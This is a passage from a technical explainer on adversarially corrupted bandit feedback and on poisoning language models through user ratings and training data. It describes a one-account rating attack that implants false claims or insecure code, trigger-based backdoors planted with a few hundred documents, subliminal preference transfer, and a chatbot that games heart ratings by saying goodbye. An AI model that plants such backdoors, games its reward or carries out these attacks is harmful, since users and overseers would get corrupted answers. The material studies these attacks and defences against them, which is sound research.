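To avoid having to know the budget, Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log_2 T$ copies of the algorithm, called layers. In each round the learner picks one layer at random, choosing layer $\ell$ with probability about $2^{-\ell}$, and only that layer acts and learns. Layer 5 gets about one round in 32, so if a weak adversary has a budget of 30, less than one unit of corruption reaches that layer on average, and slightly wider intervals are enough to absorb it. Layer 1 gets half the rounds and may well drop the wrong headline. But when a layer drops a headline, all the layers chosen more often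 must drop it too, so the layers that learn from cleaner data eventually override the others.

The price is time. A layer that can tolerate a budget of $C_{\max}$ acts in only about one round in $C_{\max}$, so it needs about $C_{\max}$ times as long to identify a bad arm. Meanwhile the faster layers may keep picking that arm. Write $\Delta_a$ for the gap between arm $a$'s average reward and the best arm's. The regret is then of order

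$$(1+KC_{\max})\sum_{a}\frac{1}{\Delta_a},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where the sum leaves out the best arm. Corruption multiplies the regret. For a million rounds and a weak budget of 417, the fuller version of this bound gives about 61,500 clicks for the two headlines, with constants ignored. Lykouris and colleagues score regret on the recorded rewards, and the guarantee on the true rewards is the same.

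### Giving bad arms another chance

Gupta and colleagues found a bound in which the amount of corruption is added instead of multiplied. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), never drops an arm. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, it estimates the gap $\hat\Delta$ between each arm and the best one, using only data from the previous epoch. It then gives each arm a number of trials proportional to $1/\hat\Delta^2$, in random order.

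Forgetting has mostly helped the attacker so far, but here it helps the learner. Corruption in one epoch distorts the trials in the next, and after that its influence fades quickly. With high probability the regret on the true rewards is at most of order

$$KC_{\max}+\sum_a\frac{1}{\Delta_a},$$

again up to logarithms, against a weak adversary whose budget the learner doesn't know.

Gupta and colleagues also describe an attack that makes BARBAR lose this much. One arm always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. The attacker spends the whole budget in one epoch making the good arm pay nothing too. All the arms then look equally good, so in the next epoch BARBAR tries each of them about $C_{\max}$ times, though only one of them pays.

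BARBAR is more useful for the growth rates it establishes than as an algorithm for running a news site. With two headlines and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in the proof make the first epoch about 17,000 rounds long, and the algorithm shows both headlines equally often throughout that epoch. So in 10,000 rounds the site would lose about 1,000 clicks even with no attacker. An engineer would choose smaller constants, but the proof wouldn't cover them.

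### One rule for honest and hostile data

Tsallis-INF contains no layers or epochs and makes no attempt to detect an attack. In Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, the learner keeps importance-weighted loss totals $\hat L(a)$, just as Exp3 does, but turns them into probabilities differently. In round $t$ it picks arm $a$ with probability

$$p_t(a)=\frac{t}{\big(\hat L(a)-x_t\big)^2},$$

where $x_t$ is whatever number below all the totals makes the probabilities add up to 1. An arm's probability therefore falls with the square of its distance behind the leader, where in Exp3 it falls exponentially.

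On uncorrupted data, B's total loss exceeds A's by about $0.2t$ after $t$ rounds. The algorithm then shows B with probability roughly $t/(0.2t)^2 = 25/t$. Over $T$ rounds, these probabilities add up to about $25\ln T$ showings of B, so regret grows logarithmically, as it does for UCB1. If an adversary picks all the losses, regret is still at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$.

A short argument shows how one rule can do both. The blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* gives it for honest data, and it extends to corrupted data. Take two arms with gap $\Delta$, and let $p_t$ now stand for the probability of picking the worse one. Whatever the losses are, the regret $R$ on the recorded rewards satisfies

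$$R \le c\sum_t\sqrt{\frac{p_t}{t}} \le \frac12\sum_t\Big(\Delta p_t+\frac{c^2}{\Delta t}\Big)$$

for some constant $c$. The second step uses the fact that $\sqrt{uv}$ is at most the average of $u$ and $v$. On honest data the regret equals $\Delta\sum_t p_t$, and corruption can reduce it by at most $2C_{\max}$, so $\Delta\sum_t p_t \le R+2C_{\max}$. Substituting this on the right and solving for $R$ gives

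$$R \le \frac{c^2}{\Delta}(1+\ln T)+2C_{\max}.$$

Zimmert and Seldin's sharper version replaces the last term with one that grows as $\sqrt{C_{\max}}$ when the budget is large. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) tightens the bound further. The algorithm doesn't need the budget as an input.

For a million rounds and a weak budget of 417, Zimmert and Seldin's bound, including constants, is about 1,130 recorded clicks. Converting to genuine clicks adds at most 834, for a total of about 2,000. The conversion also shows that the corruption term on true rewards needs no factor of $K$, which settles, at least for average regret, a question Gupta and colleagues left open.

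A bound on average regret does not rule out a large loss in a single run. Lykouris and colleagues proved that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on honest data must, for some corruption budgets, have a constant chance of losing order $C_{\max}$, even on the recorded rewards. Tsallis-INF's average regret can still grow as slowly as $\sqrt{C_{\max}}$ because runs with negative regret offset the bad ones, but a site that runs the algorithm only once has no other runs to offset a bad one.

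### When the attacker sees the draw

None of these three guarantees limits the damage in terms of $C$, the strong adversary's budget. Layers and random draws dilute corruption only if the attacker can't choose the rounds in which corruption affects the learner.

Importance weighting makes this worse. Suppose the site shows A with probability $p$ and divides A's recorded reward by $p$. A weak adversary, who prepares a change of size $c$ to A's reward in advance, moves the estimate by $c/p$ with probability $p$, or by $c$ on average. A strong adversary waits until the site shows A before making the change, so he always moves the estimate by the full $c/p$. If $p$ is 1%, erasing one click lowers A's estimated total by 100. This lowers $p$ further, so the next erased click has an even larger effect.

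Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, designed ExpRb to counter this. It is the version of Exp3 that Ma and Zhou attacked in the experiments described earlier. ExpRb records the lowest probability $q$ at which it has drawn each arm so far. Whenever it draws an arm at a new low $p<q$, it adds a bonus to the recorded reward before dividing by $p$:

$$\min\Big\{\gamma\Big(1-\frac{p}{q}\Big),\,1\Big\}.$$

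The developer sets $\gamma$ to the attacker's budget. With $\gamma=417$, even a fall in A's probability from 0.5 to 0.499 gives a bonus of 0.83. The bonuses are large enough to make up for anything the attacker could have erased. But an arm gets a bonus only when its probability reaches a new low, so the bonuses across all arms total at most about $\gamma K\ln T$.

The regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{KT\ln K}+KC\ln T$$

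for any sequence of true rewards fixed in advance, against a strong adversary whose budget the learner knows. Yang and colleagues score the learner's own earnings on the recorded rewards, but scoring them on the true ones changes the result by at most $C$.

In the attack on UCB1, erasing 417 clicks made the site lose about 199,900 clicks over a million rounds. Ignoring constants, ExpRb's bound for the same budget is $1{,}177 + 11{,}522$, or about 12,700. Over 10,000 rounds with a budget of 279, the bound is about 5,300, which is uninformative because the site could lose at most 2,000 clicks. The bound becomes informative only when the budget is below about 100.

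If the click rates are fixed, the widened intervals of Lykouris and colleagues do better. Their method follows a predictable rotation, so its guarantee doesn't depend on hiding the next action and also holds against a strong adversary. With their interval widths, a budget of 417 and a 5% chance of failure, the site drops B after at most about 20,600 showings.

| | 10,000 rounds, $C=279$ | 1,000,000 rounds, $C=417$ |
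|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| UCB1 under attack loses at least | about 1,900 | about 199,900 |
| ExpRb loses at most (constants ignored) | no useful bound | about 12,700 |
| Widened intervals lose at most | about 1,000 | about 4,100 |

The method's loss of 1,000 clicks in the last row is no better than picking headlines by coin toss, because 10,000 rounds don't give it enough evidence to drop either headline. Over a million rounds it protects the site, but without an attack it would lose about 1,600 clicks, compared with about 360 for ordinary intervals. It also can't bring B back after dropping it, so it couldn't adjust when the students arrive at the start of term. ExpRb's guarantee covers changing rewards, but it only limits the loss relative to always showing the best single headline.

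### When nobody knows the budget

A site rarely knows how many records an intruder can alter. This matters little against a weak adversary, because BARBAR and Tsallis-INF adapt to the amount of corruption, but it matters a great deal against a strong one. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most $R_0$ on honest data, then on some problem a strong adversary with a budget of $2R_0$ can make the algorithm's regret grow in proportion to $T$.

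The reason, as with the attack on UCB1, is that a learner with low regret on honest data leaves the attacker few rewards to falsify. An algorithm with the usual regret of order $\sqrt T$ on honest data can therefore fail against a corruption budget of order $\sqrt T$. To tolerate more, it has to accept higher regret when nobody attacks. A developer can choose how much higher by guessing the attacker's budget. If the guess is too high, the site experiments more than it needs to, and if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, as happened with ExpRb in Ma and Zhou's experiment.

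Bogunovic and colleagues' algorithm for an unknown budget, Robust Phased Elimination, has a regret bound with a term of order $C^2$, so the bound stops being useful once $C$ reaches about $\sqrt T$. Wang and colleagues, whose test for attackable linear bandits was described earlier, successfully attacked the algorithm with corruption of order $T^{4/5}$. Their result is consistent with the bound because $T^{4/5}$ is far above $\sqrt T$. They also found that plain LinUCB keeps learning under any corruption that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, so by this measure Robust Phased Elimination tolerates no more corruption than LinUCB.

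### Linear bandits

Real recommenders are closer to the linear bandits described earlier than to a choice between two headlines. In these bandits, $d$ features describe each action, and the learner has to estimate one weight for each feature.

A standard algorithm such as LinUCB estimates the weights by least squares and gives each action a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus for the action with features $x_t$ is proportional to

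$$u_t=\sqrt{x_t^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}x_t},$$

where the matrix $\Sigma_t$ summarises the features of the actions tried so far. If the learner has hardly ever tried anything similar, $u_t$ is large. A single reward then has a strong influence on the estimates, which makes it a good one to corrupt.

He and colleagues limit this influence. When they fit the weights, they count each observation with importance

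$$\min\Big\{1,\frac{\alpha}{u_t}\Big\},$$

so that surprising observations count for less. A change of size $c_t$ to a reward can then add at most $\alpha|c_t|$ to the estimation error, on the scale that the learner uses for its confidence intervals. All the changes together add at most $\alpha C$. If the learner knows $C$, it can set $\alpha$ to about $\sqrt d/C$. The corruption then does no more harm to the estimates than ordinary noise, which contributes an error of about $\sqrt d$ on the same scale.

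Counting observations for less also slows honest learning, and the final regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T+dC$$

on the true rewards, up to logarithms, against a strong adversary. Earlier methods that corrected for corruption without this weighting had a term of order $dC\sqrt T$. With 20 features, a million rounds and a budget of 417, that term is over 8 million and guarantees nothing. He and colleagues' bound is about 28,000, with constants and logarithms ignored.

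Bogunovic and colleagues proved that the term $dC$ is unavoidable. Suppose a site has ten headlines with nothing in common, so that each needs its own feature, and readers always click on one of them and never on the others. A strong adversary with a budget of 100 erases the first 100 clicks. In the first 1,000 rounds, at least one headline must be shown 100 times or fewer. If that is the one readers click on, the site has seen no clicks and has lost at least 900 clicks. This argument assumes a learner that doesn't randomize, but a similar one for a learner that does gives about half that loss. The same example shows that ExpRb's term of order $KC\ln T$ can be improved by at most the logarithmic factor.

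He et al. assume that the true weights stay fixed. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, October 2026) allows an adversary to choose new weights in every round while a strong adversary also corrupts the feedback. Changing the weights can't imitate this corruption, because the weights are chosen before the learner draws an action and the corruption can depend on which action it drew.

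Algorithms for changing weights rely on importance weighting, which brings back the magnification by $1/p$. The best earlier method, from 2024, avoided it but had regret of order $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$. Di and Gu instead give each action a radius, a number that can grow but never shrink. The radius, not $1/p$, determines how far one corrupted reward can move the estimates. The algorithm computes the radii together with the probabilities, and an extra term in its update rule offsets the remaining errors.

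Their regret is of order $d\sqrt T+dC$, the same as for fixed weights. With 20 features, the $d\sqrt T$ term is smaller than the corresponding term in the 2024 bound by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The bound holds with high probability for regret measured on the true rewards, and the learner must know both $C$ and $T$. It matches the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. But if the actions form a continuous range, the algorithm has to replace them with a grid whose size grows exponentially with $d$. It is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate.

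The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Adversary | Must know the budget? | Rewards that count | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | weak | no | recorded or true | $(1+KC_{\max})\sum 1/\Delta_a$ |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | weak | no | true | $KC_{\max}+\sum 1/\Delta_a$ |
| Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin) | weak | no | recorded | $\sum 1/\Delta_a+\sqrt{C_{\max}\sum 1/\Delta_a}$ |
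| ExpRb (Yang and colleagues) | strong | yes | recorded; true adds at most $C$ | $\sqrt{KT}+KC$ |
| Uncertainty weighting (He and colleagues) | strong | yes | true | $d\sqrt T+dC$ |
| Radii, changing weights (Di and Gu) | strong | yes | true | $d\sqrt T+dC$ |

*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, November 2026) considers a milder kind of corruption, in which the attacker shifts the weights before the learner acts, so the false rewards are still linear in the features. With a finite set of actions, the corruption adds only a term of order $\sqrt C$ to the regret bound, where $C$ is now a weak adversary's budget. This is compatible with the unavoidable loss of order $C$ only because regret here includes the corrupted rewards, as it does for Tsallis-INF.

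The size of that term depends on the smallest gap $\Delta$ between the best action and any other. Zhao and Tan construct problems in which every learner has regret of at least order $\sqrt{C/\Delta}$, until this reaches $\sqrt T$. A smaller gap takes less corruption to hide. With infinitely many actions, the gaps can shrink towards zero. In one such problem with only two features, corruption of about $\sqrt T$ forces regret of order $C^{2/3}$, so no algorithm can guarantee regret of order $\sqrt C$ for every continuous set of actions.

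## Poisoning language models through user feedback

The learners in these theorems choose among $K$ known actions, or among actions described by $d$ features. A chatbot that trains on its users' ratings has a similar problem with far more actions, because it chooses among all the answers it could write. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw, and Cursor trains its coding agent on programmers' reactions.

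### Ratings as bandit feedback

Preference training makes a language model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. The model answers a user's question by drawing each word at random from the probabilities it computes, and the user may then press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is bandit feedback, with each complete answer as an arm, because it is unknown how the user would have rated any other answer.

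*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes question answering as a bandit problem in which the next prompt doesn't depend on the last answer. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) treats each possible response to a question as an arm, and *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) compares training to a contextual bandit that updates in batches. The two 2026 papers use questions with checkable answers, so the reward shows whether an answer is right, whereas a thumbs-up shows only that one user liked it.

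Unlike the news site, a chatbot lets users choose the prompts. An attacker on the news site has to wait for the site to show him a headline, but a chatbot user can write a prompt that makes a particular answer likely and then rate that answer.

The comparison with bandits also fails because one update to a language model changes many answers. UCB1 keeps a separate average for each headline, so a click on A doesn't change its estimate for B. A language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so when a user approves one sentence, the model's answers to questions that user never asked can change. This also makes attacks harder to analyze. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preference labels are discrete and shape the model only indirectly, so the effect of one corrupted label is harder to work out than in attacks on ordinary bandits.

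### An attack that needs only an account

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with no more access than any other user. The attacker can write prompts and rate the answers, but can't write the answers or edit the training data. The attacker wants the model to give other users a false claim or insecure code.

If the model hardly ever makes the false claim, the attacker has few chances to approve it. He writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a true statement or the false one, then approves the false statement and disapproves the true one. In a stronger version of the attack, the prompt also contains the question he expects other users to ask.

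A short calculation shows why even odds suit him. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where training can raise or lower the score $s$. Training on an approved answer increases $\ln p$, and

$$\frac{d\ln p}{ds} = 1-p,$$

so approving an answer that the model always gives has no effect. But the attacker gets a false answer to approve in only a fraction $p$ of his attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. If $p$ were 1%, he would need about 25 times as many attempts for the same effect.

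The prompts came fairly close to even odds. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two open models with about 7 billion parameters gave it 47% (Qwen 2.5) and 68% (Zephyr). Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only for this check. They then mixed poisoned ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset and trained Zephyr on the mixture. Most of the experiments used KTO, which trains a model on individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, making approved answers more probable and disapproved ones less so.

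In the standard experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

| Attack | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal | 51–65% | little change |
| Fake financial news | 81% | little change |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |
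| Invented animal, examples inserted directly | 97% | 93% |

Before training, the model chose the false claim about the animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. The basic attack raised this to 51%, and including the expected question raised it to 65%. Each question had only two options, so random guessing would have produced 50%, and the basic attack left the model with almost no preference for either answer. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a routine benchmark would not have exposed the attack.

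The fake-news result is stronger, although the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time before any poisoning. Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings of unrelated answers push it in unrelated directions and cancel little of the attack.

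The model mostly didn't repeat the false claims when asked open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. In experiments with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news even when 40% of the data were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. When the researchers inserted the false answers directly into the training data, without the attacker's special prompts, it gave them 93% of the time. So preference training can implant a false claim, but a claim learned from an odd prompt doesn't easily carry over to an ordinary question. The table's two columns are only roughly comparable, because the open-ended tests used separately trained models with a lower learning rate and three passes through the data.

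The code attack did carry over to open-ended solutions, where the trained model switched off a security check 60% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to make it assert a new fact that contradicts its existing knowledge.

The attack was much weaker with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although the paper calls the attack's effects with DPO and KTO comparable. It is unclear from the paper whether the 11% for DPO is the rate of false choices or the increase in that rate, but either is far below the result with KTO.

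These results come from a simulation with one batch of feedback and small open models. A commercial service might discard suspicious ratings or limit how many it takes from each account. But one person could supply 100 ratings in an afternoon. If the service retrained often, an attacker could also try again on each new version, which Hillel and colleagues didn't test.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

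Kloft and Laskov's attacker had to send more requests as honest traffic grew. If 100 bad ratings work almost as well among 10,000 good ones as among a few hundred, a large user base offers much less protection than it did in their case.

The best-known evidence that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough comes from an attack through documents in the training text rather than through user feedback. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on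 more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The examples were demonstrations of what to write, not ratings.

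This result has limits. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in the original training would survive the whole process of turning the model into a safe assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the finding concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior.

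Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite pattern in *Phantom Transfer*, where they tried to give a model a general liking for a person, country or religion. For example, they told one model to write short answers while feeling positive about Catholicism, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. A second model trained on the remaining answers still became more likely to name Catholicism as its favorite religion. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples did not make the attack more effective when their share stayed at 40%.

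A reader's comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a blog post by the same researchers, offers a plausible explanation. Souly and colleagues' clean data never contained the trigger, so it didn't contradict what the model had learned about the trigger. Draganov and colleagues were trying to change the model's behavior everywhere, so every clean example counteracted the poisoning, much as honest requests pull back the centroid detector's mean.

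On this view, an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples among the data relevant to the targeted behavior. For a secret trigger, that share is 100% however large the dataset is. It may also be close to 100% for a false claim about an obscure animal, because ordinary users hardly ever ask about that animal. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to be ruder to everyone would have to outweigh far more honest ratings. This would explain why Hillel and colleagues' clean data, which came from general conversations, had so little effect. But nobody has tested this explanation by adding honest ratings on the attacked topic.

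Clean data on the same task can even help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, a copy trained on both answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and training on 20 times as many of them produced at most 4% German answers.

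Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, let $a$ be the part of the German habit that the trained model attributes to the number task, and $b$ the part it attributes to the name. Every poisoned example contains both, so those examples establish only that

$$a+b=1.$$

Training can satisfy this by attributing the habit mostly to the task, which leaves $b$ small. The test questions have nothing to do with numbers, so only $b$ matters there, and the model answers in English. The clean lists contain the task without the name and show no German habit, so they make $a=0$ and $b=1$. The name alone then triggers the German answers.

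The effect also appeared without a hidden signal. Clarke and colleagues used 600 examples in which the model gave Michael outdated names for birds. When the model was trained on these alone, at most 10% of its answers to Michael on other subjects sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which it gave other users modern bird names raised this to 72%. A developer therefore can't establish that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone. These experiments used demonstrations instead of ratings, so they don't show whether thumbs-up data have the same effect.

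### What ordinary users reward

An attacker's ratings are mixed with honest ones, which have problems too. Many users never press a rating button and instead react in words, by saying "great job" or rephrasing the question. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports extracting more than 170,000 such reactions from chat logs and using them to train models.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a free service that recorded its users' chats. They labeled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' messages late in long conversations were feedback. Most of this feedback was complaints or corrections, and praise was rare.

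In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen prompts. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training and used praise to encourage it to go further. They may not have intended to affect anyone else's chatbot, but a company that trained on their praise would reward the same answers that a deliberate poisoner might praise. Liu and colleagues also found that training a model towards praised answers and away from criticized ones can make it worse.

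In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user complaints are useful. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers. A small model fixed the error 78% of the time when it saw a simulated user's complaint, compared with 43% when it didn't. Real complaints also helped, although those measurements are less reliable. But when another model compared revisions of answers to real users, made with and without the complaint, it often preferred the one that still had the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this bias made feedback look less useful in earlier studies.

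They also found that much feedback applies only to the person who gave it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe may reasonably complain that it isn't vegan, but other users may want cheese. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints and corrections as ones that should affect the answers to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. If a company trains on all the complaints, even sincere ones can therefore make the model's answers worse for other users.

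Users can also give high ratings to answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find those that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as by confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users were less positive when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but those who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Users usually rate an answer before they can find out whether the advice was good.

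Models trained on preferences may not all learn this bias. The same study tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answers it scored highest had little effect on the rate of disempowering answers.

Meta tested training its chatbot directly on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. They then trained the chatbot to give answers that scored higher on this prediction, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its messages containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users often send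 a heart when a conversation ends, so the chatbot had learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly.

Because hearts are rare, a small group of users could have a large influence. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the reward model's million training examples. At the original rate, those 100,000 hearts would come from roughly 100 million messages. An attacker who gave 1,000 of the hearts would account for 0.001% of the messages but 1% of the hearts. Like importance weighting, the adjustment gives rare feedback more influence whether or not it is honest. Han and colleagues note that some feedback is adversarial, but they did no major filtering and relied on the separate safety score to limit the damage. That score might catch an answer that helps someone build a weapon, but probably not a false report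 about a company.

Microsoft's Tay is the most commonly cited case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about training on feedback. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability, but didn't say what the vulnerability was. In some of its offensive tweets, Tay was repeating users' words at their request. A chatbot can do that without learning anything, so it isn't clear how much of the damage came from updates to the model.

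### Which regret guarantees still apply

The number of possible answers is enough to make the earlier bounds useless for language models. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments can write about $10^{450}$ different answers of 100 fragments each. If each answer is an arm, Exp3's bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ exceeds the number of rounds for any amount of feedback a company could collect.

The arms of a linear bandit share a set of weights, as a language model's answers do, so its regret bound can depend on the number of weights, $d$, instead of the number of arms. But for a model like Zephyr, with 7 billion weights, a regret of $d\sqrt T$ falls below $T$ only after $d^2$, or about $5\times10^{19}$, ratings. Developers often adjust only a small part of a model, but even 10 million weights would require $10^{14}$ ratings. A language model also isn't linear in its weights. In a linear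 bandit, the features specify exactly how a reward for one arm should change the estimates for the others, but nobody has such a formula for how approval of one answer changes a chatbot's other answers.

The guarantees against weak adversaries also rely on random draws that the attacker can't influence. A chatbot draws its answers at random too, but Hillel and colleagues' attacker can write a prompt that makes it give the false answer about half the time, so he needs only about two attempts to get it. Contextual bandit theory can allow for prompts chosen by an adversary, but only if the learner has a reliable model of how rewards depend on prompts and answers.

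KTO and DPO weren't designed to provide these guarantees. KTO doesn't use importance weighting, and neither method includes the exploration bonuses or limits on influence that the robust bandit algorithms use. Those algorithms also observe an outcome after every action, whereas a chatbot's users leave most answers unrated, and someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain about it. A chatbot can therefore repeat a mistake thousands of times without getting the evidence against it that a bandit gets each time it picks a bad arm.

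The corruption budget is misleading for the same reason. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, 100 false ratings use a budget of at most 100. A bound proportional to the budget would limit the total loss to some multiple of 100. No such bound covers the model that chose false headlines 73% of the time. It could keep giving bad answers until someone corrected it, and the total harm would depend on how many people asked.

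Even a valid bound on regret would only limit the shortfall in ratings. A chatbot that is as good as any other at flattering its users could have low regret on honest ratings and still give them bad advice.

The impossibility results apply to language models better than the guarantees do, because the argument about two worlds with the same data doesn't depend on how the learner works. If an attacker's ratings look exactly like those that honest users would give after a real event, no training method that uses only the ratings can distinguish the two cases. But a chatbot company can check many factual claims against other evidence, such as whether the S&P 500 fell by 9% yesterday.

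## Defences that add trusted information

The strongest defences against poisoning all depend on information that the attacker can't fake. This may be a batch of clean examples, the distribution of honest inputs, a few verified outcomes, or a known limit on the attacker's share of the data.

Adversarial training adds no trusted information. In *Online AutoML*, the model trained on extra examples made with the same methods as the attack. This sometimes helped, but when there was no attack, it cut one decision tree's accuracy from 94.2% to 5.8%. A model could score 94.2% by always giving the more common answer and 5.8% by always giving the rarer one, so neither version of the tree seems to have learned much.

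### Filters built from clean data

A filter discards suspicious inputs before the model trains on them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied when this protects a linear classifier that updates after every example. The attacker knows the filter's rule and wants to move the weights to a target, such as the exact opposite of the honest model. They compared three filters:

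- The norm filter discards inputs that are too large overall.
- The centroid filter discards inputs that lie too far from the average of their class.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line that joins the two class averages.

The centroid and slab filters take the averages from an initial dataset that the attacker can't touch.

The norm filter is nearly always weak because small inputs always pass, and an attacker can send small inputs that each move the weights towards a target. The number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants.

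A tight slab filter can stop the attacker completely. Suppose the averages for spam and legitimate email lie on opposite sides of zero. If the filter's limit is tight enough, every example that gets through lies on the same side as the average for its label. Each update then moves the weights along the line between the averages in the same direction as honest data would, so no number of poisoned examples can reverse them.

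In experiments on four datasets, the slab filter could resist the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean data. It protected the model best overall when a tenth of the stream was poisoned. Error rates were usually lowest with limits that kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Tighter limits slowed learning too much, and looser ones let the poison work quickly.

The difficulty of the task matters as much as the filter. Wang and colleagues describe a task with 10,000 features in which each honest example has just one nonzero feature. An honest example of size 1 adjusts one weight, an average of 0.0001 per weight, while a hostile example of the same size can move all 10,000 weights by about 0.01 each. With one hostile example for every ten honest ones, the attacker moves the weights about ten times as far on average as the honest data does. The attacker can make the model misclassify at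 least half of the first million honest examples, even though a norm filter checks every input.

The slab filter restricts only one direction, so an attacker with a narrower goal than reversing the whole model may get past it. The filter also becomes outdated as email changes, so one that uses class averages from last year's email may reject honest email today. If the operator recomputes the averages from recent email, the attacker can poison the filter itself, as he could poison the centroid detector.

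### Declining to answer

Even an attacker who can't falsify labels can choose inputs that the model is likely to get wrong. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner abstain, or decline to predict. Each input is either drawn afresh from a fixed distribution or chosen freely by the attacker. Every label is correct, but the learner isn't told which inputs came from the attacker. It is penalised for every wrong prediction, but for abstaining only when the input didn't come from the attacker.

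Suppose a spam filter gives each email a score, and every email above an unknown cutoff is spam. The set of possible cutoff rules has infinite Littlestone dimension, so an attacker can keep forcing mistakes if the filter has to classify every email.

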